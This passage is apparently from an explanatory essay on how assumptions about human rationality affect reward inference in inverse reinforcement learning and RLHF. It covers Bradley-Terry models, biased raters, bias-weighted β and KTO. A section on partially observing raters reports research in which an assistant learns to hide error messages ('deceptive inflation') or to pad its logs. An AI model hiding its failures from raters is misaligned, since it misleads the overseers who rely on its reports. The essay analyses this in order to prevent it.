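More recent work supports slightly underestimating the human's rationality when data are scarce. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that estimates a distribution over possible rewards. They tested it on simulated experts with four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and gave the method each of the four values of β in turn. With a single demonstration, the method did best when it assumed the expert was less rational than it really was. With more demonstrations, using the correct β mattered more, though a slight underestimate still seemed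 safer than an overestimate. They scored the method by how much probability it gave to the best action in new situations, so the results do not show whether it inferred the right reward.

The harm from a wrong β also depends on whether the scale of the reward can change. Villin and colleagues let it vary up to a maximum size, so a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. More demonstrations do not remove the resulting loss, which includes their bonus for unpredictability, but it grows at most with the square of the mismatch. The limit for a 10% mismatch is therefore a twenty-fifth of the limit for 50%.

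On the doctor's scale, the two losses add up to 1, so an observer who assumes the wrong β will misestimate c. Suppose she weighs the evidence correctly but is noisy, with β = 10 and c = 0.2. An observer who assumes β = 20 infers a c of 0.14, and one who assumes β = 5 infers 0.32. Underestimating β produces the larger error in c here, although software using either estimate would treat the right patients in this ward. The observer can avoid both errors by estimating the two losses separately and taking their ratio.

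Freeing the scale is equivalent to fitting β along with c, so that remedy works for a doctor who is noisier or steadier than the observer thinks, but not for one who neglects base rates and makes no random errors. Villin and colleagues exclude perfectly consistent experts from their guarantees because their method needs some randomness in the choices to recover the reward.

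## Biased comparisons in the training of language models

Companies use the noisy-rational model to learn what people want from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or a variant of it.

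### From comparisons to a reward

The standard formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward, σ is the logistic function, and developers usually set β to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, A's score ends up log 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's.

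This is the noisy-rational model for two options. Suppose a hospital trains a program this way, and the doctor compares an answer that recommends treating a patient with one that advises against it. If the difference in reward is q − c, this formula gives the same probabilities as the earlier formula for her treatment decisions.

Setting β to 1 only fixes the scale of the scores, but using the same β for every comparison assumes that raters are equally reliable whatever they are judging. If they are, and they see everything that matters, unlimited comparisons determine every score up to an additive constant, since each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

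The formula does not account for consistent errors. Suppose raters value an answer by its quality, but unintentionally add 1 to its value for every extra hundred words. If two answers are equally good but one is a hundred words longer, they will choose the longer one 73% of the time. A reward model that includes this bonus for length fits their choices perfectly, and the language model learns to write longer answers. Hiring more raters with the same habit only makes the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. Similarly, if raters favoured a confident tone regardless of quality, the language model would learn to sound confident.

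One way to represent such errors is to give each feature of an answer its own β. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do this for people who compare the movements of a robot arm. They write the reward as a sum of features φ with weights w, so that

log-odds of preferring A = sum over features of β_l × w_l × (φ_l(A) − φ_l(B))

Evidence neglect means that β_l = 0 for the ignored feature, and overweighting means that β_l is too high. But choices depend only on the product of β_l and w_l, so a rater who gives length three times the weight she thinks it deserves makes the same choices as one who cares about length three times as much.

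Merker and colleagues avoid this problem by influencing what people attend to. Their robot works out which features a person's earlier demonstrations left unclear, such as how close a coffee cup may pass to a human. It then asks her to compare movements that differ in those features, tells her to concentrate on them, and sets β to zero for the rest. In simulation, directing the questions this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved the inferred reward. A person who ignored the instruction and kept attending to other features would mislead the robot. Developers could try something similar with language models by asking raters to check an answer's sources and disregard its length.

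### Raters who see only part of what happened

Telling raters to pay attention cannot help if they have no access to the evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise to check answers and computer programs. These people overestimated how well the models had performed.

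Lang and colleagues add the rater's beliefs to the Bradley-Terry formula. After seeing an observation, such as a log file, she assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. She values the observation at the average value of those courses of events, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses between two observations with the formula's usual noise. A developer who applies standard RLHF without accounting for her beliefs learns how good the system's behaviour looks to her rather than how good it is.

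Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The values below are invented. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one with a visible error −5, a failed one with a hidden error −6, and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely.

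| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −3 |

Standard RLHF would train this assistant to hide its errors unless the rater were at least 83% sure that an empty log concealed a failure. The rater's mistake resembles that of the doctor who infers nothing from the nurse's silence, since in both cases someone has chosen what to show. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the assistant switched from hiding its errors to leaving them visible at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

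Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the software logs only errors, a successful installation also leaves an empty log, and a distrustful rater will assume that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce long logs to prove that it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation.

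They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever standard RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, provided that each course of events always produces the same observation. The reason is an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, the rater either overestimates it more or underestimates it less than the best policy. Lang and colleagues define deception by its effect on the rater's beliefs, so the result does not depend on the assistant's intentions.

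### When modelling the rater's beliefs recovers the reward

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for her beliefs, but not always completely. Two reward functions lead to the same choices if, whatever she observes, the difference between their values averages to the same constant under her beliefs. In the installation example, she sees the same log after a success whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages, so her choices determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors can fit her choices just as well if it undervalues ordinary success enough to keep that average the same, and an assistant trained on it would again hide errors. In the example with long logs, the rater's choices do determine the values.

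Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four. The corrected method chose the best action in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the choices had left the reward ambiguous. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred values. But in a realistic task, nobody could write down a rater's probability for every possible course of events.

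Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. In one of their examples, a rater judges computer programs on validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security flaws. Suppose she gives 5 to a valid program whose security flaw she misses, and −3 to an otherwise identical program whose flaw she notices. (These scores are invented too.) A developer who knows what she noticed can infer that a flaw is worth −8 to her, and that the program she liked also deserves −3. A developer who assumes that she noticed both flaws has two conflicting scores for the same features. If her other scores show that validity is worth 5, the best compromise is to value a flaw at −4, half the true penalty.

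If an evaluator never notices flaws, her scores contain no information about them, and a reward function that favours flaws fits her scores as well as one that penalises them. Lang and Forré prove that the developer can recover her values if every true combination of features is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes she has seen. The developer can therefore recover her values even if she misjudges some programs, as long as she judges enough others correctly and the developer knows which ones she misjudged.

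They also relax the requirement to know her beliefs exactly. A broader model is enough if it can represent every pairing of values and feedback that the correct model allows, and if the feedback still leaves no ambiguity about the values. Broadening the model makes the second condition harder to meet. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, which may already contain the concepts that raters use. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

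### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try a less ambitious approach, which needs no model of what the rater believes. A language model reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

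β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. Horter and colleagues used validation data to help choose both. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so most of the fall in β happens between D = 0.3, where β is 0.95, and D = 0.5, where it is 0.05.

A calculation shows why β has to vary between choices. Suppose that for each question, three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With a fixed β, the best-fitting reward favours the biased answer by log(3)/β, so changing β changes the size of the error but not its direction. If the correct choice has a β of 0.95 and the biased choices have a β of 0.05, the best-fitting reward favours the correct answer by about 2.5. The correct answer gets the higher reward whenever its β is more than three times that of the biased choices.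 But if no rater chose the correct answer, the biased answer would get the higher reward however low its β, because a low β only weakens the evidence for the chosen answer and never turns it into evidence against that answer.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 questions on eight biases, including base-rate neglect and insensitivity to sample size. The CogBias dataset has about 30,000 questions on 30 biases, of which they left out stereotyping. For each question, the researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one. Instead of asking raters to choose, they labelled the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, which then answered new questions. The table shows the share of CogBias questions it answered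 correctly, compared with 42.4% before training.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every unbiased one, other fixed values of β and random values did no better than β = 1. On BRU, the model trained with the adjusted β answered 49.2% of questions correctly, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. The adjusted β score was 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions the improvement was not statistically significant. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

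D needs to describe the rater's choice as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues estimated only whether a question was likely to provoke a bias, the BRU score fell back to 9.4%. A rater who uses the base rate correctly in a problem that misleads most people provides valuable information, which a β based on the question alone would discard.

The results depend heavily on the language model that detects the bias. On CogBias, Horter and colleagues first calibrated this detector with 20 labelled examples of each bias, and reversed its scores for the biases it tended to get backwards. This requires knowing which bias each comparison involves, which ordinary feedback does not include. After calibration, the detector picked out the more biased of two choices 82.2% of the time. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the adjusted β raised the share of correct answers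 by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

Most of the labels were wrong, so the information about which answers were right must have come largely from the detector. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the detector's output alone, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed. Real raters' labels would also differ from the constructed ones, because their errors would be less uniform and many of their comparisons would have no correct answer. If a rater prefers a reassuring tone, classifying that preference as a bias involves a judgement about what she ought to want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but argue that their method intervenes only where decades of experiments show people choosing less rationally.

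### What response times can add

The time a rater takes may also indicate how much weight a comparison deserves. Horter and colleagues mention work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, who adjusted β to each comparison's estimated difficulty, using signals such as clicks and time spent.

Time can also help to measure the strength of a preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a limit on either side. Let v be the average rate at which the balance moves towards A, which represents the strength of her preference, and let a be the distance to each limit, which represents her caution. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

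P(A preferred to B) = σ(2av)

average time = (a/v) × (2 × P(A preferred to B) − 1)

The probability of a choice follows the Bradley-Terry model, with v as the difference in reward and 2a as β. Choices alone reveal only the product of a and v, which is the familiar problem of separating consistency from strength of preference. The average decision time depends on their ratio, so choices and times together determine both a and v. Suppose two raters each prefer A 73% of the time, but one takes four times as long to decide. Under the model, the slower rater is twice as cautious and her preference is half as strong.

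The calculation assumes that both raters considered the evidence. A rater who never opens the log file may decide quickly and consistently, and the model would treat her speed as a sign of a strong preference. Long answers also take longer to read, whatever the rater's preference. A developer would therefore need to allow for reading time and record which files each rater opened.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

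Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took a different idea from research on human choice. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, using a value function modelled on prospect theory. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since training began, and z the average of r over the model's own answers. The method maximises

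value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point, here z, and the diminishing effect of each further gain or loss. It drops probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. It also replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function with the logistic function, which is easier to optimise. Loss aversion is optional, and the default gives good and bad answers equal weight (λ_D = λ_U = 1).

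The experiments suggest that the method does not depend on human loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, whereas loss aversion would give bad answers more weight. When they gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Replacing the curved value function with a straight line had a larger effect, reducing the same score to 6.1%. One explanation they offer is that the curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose label strongly contradicts the model has little influence. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but may also prevent it from learning difficult ones.

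Ethayarajh and colleagues reported in 2024 that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, though they concluded that no single training objective is best everywhere. In one comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. In another, a GPT-4 judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to reference answers 65% of the time after training with KTO and 60% after training with DPO, a difference within the margin of error. *MR-Align* (2025) built on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate. KTO is appealing partly because simple approval or disapproval is easier to collect than comparisons.

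KTO attributes a value function to people and trains the model to score highly on it, without trying to find out what they would want if they made no errors. By contrast, the correction that Wakker describes removes loss aversion and probability weighting from people's choices. If a rater approves of an output because of a mistake, such as missing a flaw, KTO will reinforce the mistake just as RLHF does.

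### Language models as models of people

Horter and colleagues use a language model to recognise human errors, and Lang and Forré hope to use one to represent human beliefs. Both uses require a model that captures how people go wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compares the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large dataset of human decisions. The models were inaccurate both when simulating people and when predicting their choices, because their outputs were more rational than people's actual decisions.

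The same models drew conclusions from other people's choices much as human participants did. This similarity is only limited evidence that the models' conclusions are accurate, because people may also credit others with too much rationality. If so, people and models would misread the doctor who ignores ECGs in the same way.

Newer models often choose rationally themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models trained to reason step by step maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise, with weak loss aversion and little distortion of probabilities. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure amount 99% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher and 3% of the time when it was lower. The figures were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83% and 54% for the older GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2 was still somewhat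 cautious, taking only 28% of gambles whose expected value equalled the sure amount.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models with experiments designed to document human biases. Larger and more advanced models responded more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

These experiments measured the models' own choices, so they leave open whether the newest models have overcome the weakness that Liu and colleagues found. A model that maximises expected value could still correctly predict that people won't. Training may help. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) notes that the internal representations of an early Llama model predicted people's choices between gambles poorly until researchers trained it on such choices. The paper's own small model learned only to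 calculate, and its representations predicted people's choices best when the probabilities and amounts in its exercises appeared as often as they do in everyday life.
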